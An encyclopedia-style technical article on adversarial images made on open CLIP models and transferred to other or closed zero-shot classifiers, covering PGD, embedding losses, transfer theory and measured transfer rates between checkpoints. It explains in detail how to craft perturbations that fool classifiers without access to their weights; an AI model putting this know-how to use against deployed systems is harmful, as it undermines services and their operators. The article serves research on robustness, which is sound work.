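# Transfer of adversarial images between CLIP models and to closed zero-shot classifiers

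## CLIP zero-shot classification and how a transfer attack works

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a type of neural network that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. Given a photo and a list of labels, a CLIP model can pick the best label without training on that list. Developers also use CLIP models to search image collections, guide image generators and filter training data for other models.

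Like other image classifiers, CLIP models are vulnerable to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies them. The most direct way to compute the changes requires the model's weights. OpenAI and several other organisations have published the weights of their CLIP models, but many commercial image classifiers are closed. An attacker can still compute the changes on an open model and submit the altered image to a closed one. If the closed model also misclassifies it, the attack has transferred. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they measure it in different ways.

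### How CLIP classifies an image

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted the weights to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other 32,767 captions.

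"Closer" here means a higher cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Classification uses the same measure. The user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the label *c* whose caption *t_c* has the embedding most similar to that of the image *x*:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(t_c)\big)$$

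where *f_I* is the image encoder and *f_T* the text encoder. This is a zero-shot classifier: it needs no labelled example pictures. In practice people often write several captions per label and average their embeddings, as Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) did in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*.

The attacks covered here change only the image, so the caption embeddings stay fixed. The attacker tries to move the image embedding until a different caption's embedding is the nearest one.

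### The open checkpoints

Many groups have since trained their own CLIP models. A checkpoint is one released set of weights, and its name usually begins with its backbone, the network design of the image encoder. ResNets are convolutional networks, while ViTs (vision transformers) split the image into square patches. ViT-B/32 is a "base"-sized ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" one with patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

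| Family | Released by | Training data | Main backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | OpenAI | WebImageText, 400M pairs, never published | five ResNets; ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | LAION-400M; LAION-2B (2.3B pairs) | ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14, bigG/14 |
| DataComp | DataComp team, LAION | DataComp-1B (1.4B pairs) | ViT-B/16, L/14 |
| DFN | Apple | DFN-2B, DFN-5B | ViT-B/16, L/14, H/14 |
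| MetaCLIP | Meta | Common Crawl, 400M to 2.5B pairs | ViT-B, L/14, H/14, bigG/14 |
| EVA-CLIP | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | mostly Merged-2B (LAION-2B plus COYO-700M) | ViT-B/16, L/14, g/14, E/14 |
| SigLIP | Google DeepMind | WebLI, private | ViT-B/16, L/16, SO400M/14 |

Almost all of these load from one software library, also called OpenCLIP, which also supports ConvNeXt image encoders (a newer convolutional design). The library includes more than 80 pretrained models, according to its documentation. This makes transfer easy to study, since an experimenter can swap the surrogate (the model that supplies the gradients) or the victim (the model under test) by changing a line of code.

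CLIP models that share a backbone but differ in training data allow fairly clean comparisons. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) lists ViT-B/32 checkpoints trained on anywhere from 1.4 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. The data alone can change a model a good deal. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) compared the ImageNet accuracy of four ViT-L/14 models trained with equal compute. Accuracy on this 1,000-category benchmark was 75.5% with OpenAI's data, 72.8% with LAION-400M, 73.1% with LAION-2B and 79.2% with DataComp-1B.

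These datasets are less independent than the table suggests, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of training data. OpenAI's dataset is still private, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications therefore rely on open web-scale datasets, above all LAION's. But *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) explains that LAION built its datasets by collecting image–text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and using OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to remove pairs whose similarity fell below a threshold. The DataComp team also used an OpenAI CLIP model as a filter. Apple's researchers trained their own filter for DFN, but started from OpenAI's weights.

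Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, describe such filtering as distilling OpenAI's private data into the new dataset, and they built MetaCLIP to avoid it. They reconstructed the list of about 500,000 search terms that OpenAI had described, kept web captions that contained one of the terms, and capped how many pairs each common term could contribute. They used no trained model to select the data. MetaCLIP is therefore independent of OpenAI's weights, but it still reflects OpenAI's choices because it deliberately imitates OpenAI's recipe.

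Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) initialised EVA-CLIP's text encoders with weights from OpenAI's CLIP or from OpenCLIP, and took most of its training images from LAION-2B.

SigLIP differs most from the original CLIP. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained it on Google's own data and replaced CLIP's loss. SigLIP's loss treats every image–caption pair as a separate yes-or-no classification, whereas CLIP's trains the model to pick the caption in the batch that belongs to an image. A low transfer rate from OpenAI's CLIP to SigLIP could therefore come from the data or the loss, and testing only those two models cannot separate the two effects. Both models classify images the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives SigLIP's rule as a comparison of similarity scores across the candidate classes. Because SigLIP scales and shifts all the scores equally,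 it still picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity.

### The perturbation budget

An image file normally stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that an attacker may change any one of those values. At ε = 8/255, each value can move up or down by as much as 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Changes of this size are hard to see in a busy photograph, though a plain sky may look slightly grainy.

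The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. A 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may shift every one by the full ε. The effects of random noise of that size mostly cancel out inside the network, but an attack picks the direction of each shift so that the effects add up.

Budgets differ between studies, and a success rate at 16/255 is poor evidence of success at 4/255. Some attacks use a different kind of limit. *XSPA* (2026) alters only the pixels along a thin X across the picture, so its results cannot be placed on the ε scale.

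### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced. It needs a surrogate model, a loss (a number that measures how well the attack is going), a budget ε and a step size α. With the loss set up so that higher is better for the attacker, it goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to the original image, with each value drawn evenly from between −ε and +ε.
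2. Run the image through the surrogate and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for every colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
4. Ignore the size of each entry in the gradient and keep only its sign. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the valid colour range back inside it. This is the "projection".
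6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes one round as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J)\big)$$

where *J* is the loss and Π is the projection. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. A colour value that starts at its original level and gets pushed the same way every time reaches its limit after four rounds. From then on the attack makes progress only through values that have not yet reached their limits or whose gradient has changed sign. Some versions return the last image and others keep the one with the highest loss. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the second kind.

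### What the attacker optimises

PGD works with almost any loss, and the choice of loss determines the kind of attack. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually use cross-entropy on the correct label, which rises as the model assigns that label less probability. The same loss works for CLIP once the attacker has fixed a list of captions, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defines the attack on CLIP this way.

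With CLIP the attacker can also skip the labels and work on the embedding directly. An untargeted attack, one that succeeds with any wrong answer, can push the image embedding away from where it started:

$$\max_{\delta} \; 1 - \cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_I(x)\big)$$

where δ is the perturbation, with no entry larger than ε. Here the random start in step 1 is more than a refinement. With no noise, the perturbed image and the clean image are identical, their similarity is already at its maximum of 1, and the gradient at a maximum is zero. PGD would have no direction to move in.

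A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer that the attacker chose. It pulls the embedding towards a chosen caption *t\**, or towards a chosen picture *x\**:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(t^*)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{\delta} \; \cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_I(x^*)\big)$$

A target caption and a target picture are not interchangeable, because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in somewhat separate regions. This separation is called the modality gap, and it means that even a good caption is not very close to its picture. In example filtering code from Fang and colleagues, a similarity of 0.3 is enough for an image and a caption to count as a match. A target picture gives the attacker a point in the region where real images lie.

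An attacker can use an embedding loss without knowing the victim model's label list. But moving an image's embedding a long way does not guarantee a wrong label. If the embedding of a dog photo moves far away but "a photo of a dog" is still the nearest caption, the untargeted attack has failed.

### White-box attacks on CLIP in 2021

In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the victim are the same model. The attacker has the weights and can watch the attack work.

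Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021) tested an attack on CLIP about a week after OpenAI released the model. Fort used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with a one-word caption for each class. The model classified 87.37% of the unaltered test images correctly. Fort then picked wrong labels as targets and altered the images by following the gradient towards those labels. After fewer than 100 steps, the model typically gave the target a probability above 90%, and the pictures looked much the same as before.

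The perturbations also worked when the labels were reworded. The model classified an airplane that Fort had altered to look like a "frog" to it as a "toad" when the label list used that word instead. Long descriptions sometimes worked too, such as an animal that lives in the forest and has antlers for "deer", though much less often. So the perturbation had moved the image embedding towards many related captions. This matters for transfer because the operator of the victim model will rarely use exactly the captions that the attacker had in mind.

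Two months later, OpenAI showed that a paper note with the word "iPod" on it could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Fort's second post, *Pixels still beat text* (2021), compared the two kinds of attack. Handwritten stickers with the correct class name raised accuracy to 100% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Small pixel changes still flipped the label easily, but they often failed when Fort confined them to the sticker. When Fort moved an altered sticker onto a new picture, the model classified the picture by its true content, because the perturbation had depended on the image around it.

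These posts are demonstrations more than measurements, since Fort gave no ε or overall success rate and tested no second model. Later papers support the basic finding. *ATAC* (2025) describes CLIP as highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports the same.

### Attacking without the victim's weights

There are two main ways to attack a model whose weights are private. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the model many slightly different versions of a picture and uses its answers to estimate which changes help fool it. This can take thousands of requests, which the model's owner can log, charge for or block.

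A transfer attack uses no outputs from the victim, which receives only the finished image. The attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, and every quantity in the six steps above (the loss, the gradient, the projection) comes from the surrogate or the original picture. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service that runs the victim, or even to know which model it is. They could post the altered picture on a website, where an unknown classifier might process it later.

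The attacker cannot see the victim model's embedding space, and two CLIP checkpoints do not share one. Their coordinates have no common meaning, and their embeddings may differ in length. For example, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 produces 512 numbers per image, while its ViT-L/14 produces 768. The attacker therefore cannot aim at a location in the victim's space. The attack transfers only if the pixel pattern that moves the surrogate's image embedding towards the wrong caption also moves the victim's image embedding towards the victim's own embedding of a wrong caption.

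Resizing can also weaken the attack, because it blurs the finely tuned perturbation. The victim model may need to resize the picture, since some checkpoints take images 336 or 384 pixels wide instead of 224. Saving the picture as a compressed file has a similar effect. Attackers try to compensate with perturbations that do not depend on the details of one model, for instance by attacking several surrogates at once.

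### Why success rates are hard to compare

Studies use "attack success rate" (ASR) for several different measures. Suppose a victim classifies 100 clean images and gets 80 right. After the attack, it gets 40 right. Of the 80 images it had right before, 42 are now wrong, and of the 20 it had wrong, 2 are now right by luck. It gives the attacker's target label on 5 of the 100 images.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
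|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Absolute drop in accuracy | 80 − 40 | 40 points |
| Relative ASR | (80 − 40) / 80 | 50% |
| Share of correct answers flipped | 42 of 80 | 52.5% |
| Error rate under attack | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Targeted ASR | 5 of 100 | 5% |

All six figures describe the same experiment, so someone could accurately quote 60% to show that transfer is a serious threat or 5% to play it down. The error rate makes the attack look most successful because it includes mistakes that the victim model would have made anyway.

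Relative ASR also depends on the victim's accuracy on clean images. Suppose the same attack lowers the accuracy of each ViT-L/14 model in the *DataComp* comparison by 30 percentage points. The relative ASR would be 41% for the LAION-400M model, which starts at 72.8%, and 38% for the DataComp-1B model, which starts at 79.2%.

*XSPA* reports accuracy under attack and the absolute drop in accuracy. Under its attack, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had 40.67% accuracy and a MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 had 60.67%. Comparing these figures with another study's relative ASR requires the clean accuracy on the same images. For example, 40.67% accuracy under attack would be a relative ASR of 46% if clean accuracy were 75%, and 57% if it were 95%.

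The choice of images can also affect the result. Some experimenters keep only images that the victim originally classified correctly, or only those on which the attack fooled the surrogate. The second filter tends to raise the measured transfer rate because it excludes images on which the attack failed against the surrogate.

Targeted success rates also depend on the number of labels. A victim model that gave random wrong answers would pick the attacker's target label one time in nine (11%) on CIFAR-10 and one time in 999 (about 0.1%) on ImageNet. A targeted success rate of 10% is therefore no better than chance on CIFAR-10 but about a hundred times better than chance on ImageNet.

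## Theory: when a perturbation carries over to another model

Two CLIP checkpoints have different embedding spaces but take the same pixels as input, and the attacker changes only the pixels. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use a simple case to show why a perturbation can transfer between models with different representations. They take a network that computes a score *w · φ(x)*, where *φ(x)* is its internal representation of the image *x* and *w* is a list of weights. They then build another network with the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ(x)* and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The representations differ, but *Q* cancels out of the score, so the two networks give the same output for every image and any pixel perturbation that fools one fools the other. Similarly, rotating all of a CLIP model's image and caption embeddings together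 changes their coordinates but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

A perturbation transfers poorly if the attacker adds it to the internal representation instead of the pixels. If the representation has 512 numbers and *Q* is a random rotation, the effect on the second network averages about 3.5% of the effect on the first in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Attacks on CLIP that use embedding losses avoid this problem because they still perturb the pixels.

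Real checkpoints do not compute identical functions. Two models can label almost all photographs alike and still respond differently to small changes in them, so a theory of transfer needs a measure of how similar their responses to those changes are.

### The gradient account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived such a measure from the gradients of the two models. Let *L_t* be the victim's loss. For CLIP this could be the image's similarity to the nearest wrong caption minus its similarity to the right one, so that the victim misclassifies the image once the loss is above zero. The victim's gradient *g_t* gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ,

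$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_{t,i}$$

The attacker doesn't have *g_t*, only the surrogate's gradient *g_s*. To raise the surrogate's loss as much as possible, they move every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction given by the sign of *g_s*, so δ = ε·sign(*g_s*). Putting this δ into the formula shows what happens to the victim, whose loss changes by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$$

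An attacker with the victim's weights would use the signs of *g_t* instead, and every term in the sum would then be positive. The largest possible rise is therefore ε·Σ|*g_t,i*|. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

*R* is 1 if the two gradients agree in sign everywhere, about 0 if they agree only by chance, and negative if the attack makes the victim more confident in the right answer. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient entries affect *R*, but the sizes of the victim's entries also matter because a wrong sign lowers *R* more at a pixel to which the victim is more sensitive. If the attacker limits the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of each entry, the same argument gives the cosine of the angle between the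 two gradients.

To first order, an attack with *R* = 0.25 and a budget of 8/255 has the same effect as a single white-box step of 2/255. Whether that changes the label depends partly on how large the victim's gradient is, so *R* is not a success rate. Demontis and colleagues point out that a victim with large gradients is more vulnerable to attacks from every surrogate, and that tiny perturbations may be enough to fool it.

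An experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) suggests how much agreement an attack needs. They computed a model's own gradient, kept the correct signs for the largest 30% of entries by magnitude, and set the other signs at random. One step in that direction fooled the model on about 70% of the images it had classified correctly. This held for models trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with budgets of about 12/255 and 13/255 on the last two. The random signs contribute almost nothing to the sum, so *R* was roughly the share of the total gradient held by the top 30% of entries, which is at least 0.3. However, a real surrogate's sign errors are not random and might fall on the pixels that matter most.

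### A worked example

Take an image with only four colour values, and two surrogates, A and B.

| | Gradient | Signs used | Change in victim's loss | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | (1, −2, −1, −1) | + − − − | 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5ε | 5/5 |
| Surrogate A | (2, −1, 1, −3) | + − + − | 1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 3ε | 3/5 |
| Surrogate B | (1, −1, −2, 1) | + − − + | 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3ε | 3/5 |
| Average of A and B | (1.5, −1, −0.5, −1) | + − − − | 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5ε | 5/5 |

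A perturbation made from either surrogate's gradient has one wrong sign and keeps 60% of the white-box effect, while one made from the average of the two gradients has every sign right. Subtracting the victim's gradient from each surrogate's leaves the part peculiar to that surrogate, which is (1, 1, 2, −2) for A and (0, 1, −1, 2) for B. These parts average to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). They cancel completely in the fourth position and partly in the third, and what remains is too small to flip any of the victim's signs.

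The example uses convenient numbers. Averaging would not have helped if A and B had made the same mistake, as two surrogates from the same family may well do. The cancellation argument depends on errors being at least partly independent. So does the theorem in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which states that the perturbation approaches the best one for a whole population of models as the attacker adds independently drawn surrogates.

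### Evidence for the account, and its limits

Demontis and colleagues tested whether gradient alignment predicts transfer, using small classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, with methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. Surrogate-victim pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of black-box to white-box error. This correlation was statistically significant for both the digits and Android malware.

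A correlation of this kind could have another cause, such as the general similarity of the two models. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test, which controlled the alignment by training eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs, which is good evidence that alignment causes transfer, at least in small networks.

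This account is only local, because it treats the loss as linear around the original image, while PGD takes many steps through a curved loss. The total change in the victim's loss is roughly the sum of small changes at each step, which depend on both models' gradients at the current image. The surrogate alone determines the path, and gradients that are aligned at the start may not stay aligned along it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that across tens of model pairs, the surrogate's and victim's gradients tended to become less aligned after the first few steps. Further steps may therefore keep improving the attack on the surrogate while adding little against the victim.

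The first-order account can also underestimate transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), the cosines between different image classifiers' gradients were close to zero, which should mean weak transfer. But plots of each model's classifications along one model's gradient direction and a random direction at right angles to it showed that the decision boundaries lined up well. Two loss surfaces can differ in their fine detail and still rise together over a longer distance. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly found that, in any direction from an image, the distance to a model's decision boundary was on average greater than the distance between two models' boundaries. This favours attacks that continue well past the point where the surrogate first makes a mistake.

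Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates usually transferred better. Retraining a complex model on a new sample of the same data can change its loss considerably, so an attack on it may end at a local optimum that no other model has.

### Shared non-robust features

None of this explains why independently trained models should have similar gradients. The best-known explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that the similarity comes from the training data.

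They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that E[*y·f(x)*] > 0. It is non-robust if an attacker who stays within the budget can reverse that relationship:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Cat photos might tend to contain a faint texture that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so a model can learn to use this texture. If two models both learn it, adding it to a dog photo will push both towards "cat".

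To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that an ordinary classifier misread them, then relabelled each image with the classifier's wrong answer. For example, they labelled a dog photo "cat" if the classifier took it for a cat. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. They then trained new models on this set and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

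| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row provides the strongest evidence. Every dog photo in that training set got the same wrong label, so a model that learned the visible content would mislabel dogs. The trained model could label normal images correctly only by using what the perturbations had added, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

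To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by attacks from the ResNet-50. This is what the account predicts, though five points are a weak test of a trend. The result also fits the gradient account, because a feature that both models use adds a shared part to their gradients, while anything only one model has learned adds a part unique to that model.

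Not every adversarial perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that models could not learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues separately that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones and are less strange than the noise-like perturbations suggest.

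### What the account predicts for CLIP

If the features come from the data, adversarial images made on one CLIP model should often fool another trained on the same image–caption pairs, even if their backbones differ. Changing the data while keeping the backbone should reduce transfer, but it is unclear by how much, because this explanation requires only similar data. LAION filtered its data with an OpenAI model, so frequent transfer between OpenAI and LAION checkpoints would be consistent with the explanation but only a weak test of it.

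If strong attacks rarely transferred between accurate models with the same data and objective, that would count against the idea that shared training data explains transfer. So would finding that, among models with matched backbones and training recipes, attacks transferred as well between models trained on different data as between models trained on the same data. If a shared backbone predicted transfer better than shared data did, the data could be at most part of the explanation.

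The main challenge so far comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared encoders trained on the same images with four objectives: ordinary labels, contrastive learning, filling in masked patches, and removing noise. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between objectives, even when both models were ResNet-50s. The study also reused the relabelling idea of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to a label-trained model's non-robust features, contrastive learning reached only 43% of its normal accuracy, compared with 79% on images reduced to robust features.

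So the non-robust features that a model learns seem to depend on its objective as well as its data. This is less of a problem for transfer between CLIP models, because most of them share an objective. It might matter for SigLIP, but the contrastive method that Li and colleagues used is further from CLIP than SigLIP is, since it compares altered copies of the same picture and involves no captions.

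### Removing the surrogate's own part

If the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate hinders transfer, removing it should help. Yu, Cao and colleagues tried this with a single surrogate in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (June 2026).

They estimate the peculiar part from an image with almost no content: the average of all the images in the dataset, plus a little fresh noise at each step. A perturbation that changes the surrogate's output on this blur can't be exploiting the content of a picture, so they take it to reflect the surrogate's own quirks. At each step they add this reference perturbation to the real image and compute the gradient there, *g_r*. They do the same with an ordinary attack perturbation to get *g_m*. Then they subtract most of the overlap:

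$$d = g_m - \beta\, \frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r,\, 0)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Setting β = 0 applies no correction, and setting β = 1 removes the whole overlap. The attack adds *d* to the gradient at the current adversarial image and takes a step along the sign of the sum, as in PGD.

The test used photo captions from the Flickr30K dataset, with ε = 8/255 and eight steps. The surrogate was ALBEF, an image–text model that, unlike CLIP, mixes the two inputs inside the network. An attack succeeded if the victim ranked a correct caption first before it but not after.

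| Victim | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT backbone | 56.93% | 70.06% | +13.1 points |
| CLIP, convolutional backbone | 59.26% | 70.88% | +11.6 points |
| TCL, a close relative of ALBEF | 93.26% | 91.89% | −1.4 points |

This is roughly what the gradient account predicts. To first order, the correction helps when *g_r* points against the victim's gradient and hurts when the two point the same way. A victim closely related to the surrogate probably shares some of its quirks, so removing them should help less or even hurt. But the drop for TCL is too small to rely on, because the paper also reports 97.68% for what appears to be the same attack.

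The gains for CLIP are much larger, but β = 0.9 was the best of the eight values that Yu and colleagues tried on these same victim models. For the ViT, the gain was 9.5 points at β = 0.8 and 7.0 at β = 1. The attack also replaces one word of the caption as well as perturbing the image, and ranking captions differs somewhat from choosing among class labels.

The evidence on the mechanism is weaker. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine between the victim's gradient and the difference between the corrected and ordinary perturbations. The average was positive but tiny, at 0.0011 for the CLIP ViT and 0.0008 for the convolutional CLIP. It was highest for TCL, at 0.0082, although TCL was the only victim against which the correction did not improve the attack.

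Some supposed quirks of individual models also seem to be shared by a family of models. When Yu and colleagues used the CLIP ViT as the surrogate, perturbations made on noise or on the average image still transferred better to the convolutional CLIP than to ALBEF or TCL. The two CLIP models have different backbones, but OpenAI trained both on the same data with the same objective.

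## Measured transfer between open CLIP models

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) ran an early test of transfer between eight open CLIP checkpoints in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*. All eight were popular downloads on Hugging Face, so an attacker might reasonably guess that a victim uses one of them.

### Eight checkpoints from OpenAI and LAION

Three of the models came from OpenAI (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and five from LAION (ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14, ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-XXL). Each acted as a zero-shot classifier on four tasks: OxfordPets (37 cat and dog breeds), Food101 (101 dishes), and two subsets of ImageNet, one with 20 categories and one with 100.

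The attack took 20 PGD-style steps with a budget of 16/255 and used the untargeted embedding loss, which needs no captions. Inkawhich and colleagues also used two common methods for improving transfer: momentum, which adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one, and random resizing at about half the steps, which discourages perturbations that work at only one scale.

The attacks were mainly meant to fool detectors that flag images fitting none of the labels, but the paper also reports how often the victim models still chose the right label. The table gives the victims' average accuracy in percent, excluding any model that served as a surrogate. The first row is the average for all eight models on unaltered images.

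| Surrogate | OxfordPets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 88.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 49.9 | 17.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 46.1 | 13.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 57.6 | 19.7 | 69.6 | 56.0 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 30.2 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
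| LAION B/32 and H/14 together | 7.9 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| The same two plus DINOv2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 10.4 |

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. On OxfordPets, images made on LAION's ViT-H/14 removed about 82% of the victims' accuracy, while images made on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 removed about 36%. Attacking two LAION models at once reduced the victims' accuracy to 7.9%, and adding DINOv2, a Meta image model trained without captions, reduced it to 4.0%. Random guessing among the 37 breeds would score 2.7%.

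Transfer also varied by task. On ImageNet-20, the same two single surrogates removed only about 56% and 24% of the accuracy. Most of the gap between the two ImageNet tasks is probably due to the number of labels, since with 20 there are fewer wrong answers close to the right one than with 100. The number of labels can't fully explain the OxfordPets result, because that task has only 37, but many of its breeds look alike.

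A further test by Inkawhich and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran altered images through CLIP Interrogator, which looks for a text description that matches an image's embedding. Some descriptions changed completely, for example from a salamander to a painting of a cat. Most kept the general subject but changed the texture or became vaguer, for example from a hamburger to a sandwich. A shift of that smaller size could easily change which breed a classifier assigns to a dog without making it label the dog a train.

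### Did the choice of victims favour LAION?

Five of the eight checkpoints were trained on LAION data. A LAION surrogate shares its training data with four of its seven victims, compared with two of seven for an OpenAI surrogate. If attacks transfer more easily between models with the same training data, this mix would make the LAION surrogates look better than they are.

This table gives each victim's accuracy on OxfordPets, in percent, for four of the surrogates. Parentheses mark white-box results.

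| Surrogate | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | LAION H/14 | LAION ConvNeXt-L | LAION ConvNeXt-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 88.7 | 93.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 59.6 | 42.6 | (7.0) | 61.5 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| LAION B/32 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 33.7 | (1.0) | 27.6 | 34.0 | 45.2 | 64.5 |
| LAION L/14 | 25.5 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 23.4 | (0.5) | 7.9 | 22.4 | 34.7 |
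| LAION H/14 | 24.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 4.9 | (0.2) | 18.0 | 26.8 |

LAION's ViT-L/14 was a better surrogate than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 even against OpenAI's models, so the mix of victims does not explain LAION's lead. The two surrogates have the same backbone, but images from OpenAI's left OpenAI's ViT-B/32 at 59.6% and B/16 at 42.6%, while images from LAION's left them at 25.5% and 10.7%. The mix of victims may even have hurt LAION's averages, because both ConvNeXts, which were hard to fool, are LAION models. Images from LAION's ViT-H/14 left the three OpenAI victims at an average of 13.7% and the four other LAION models at 18.5%.

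The table also suggests that sharing the surrogate's training data made a victim only slightly easier to fool. On adversarial images made with LAION's ViT-H/14, both ViT-B/32 victims scored 24.3%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 7.2% and LAION's scored 4.9%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because LAION's filtering ties its data to OpenAI's.

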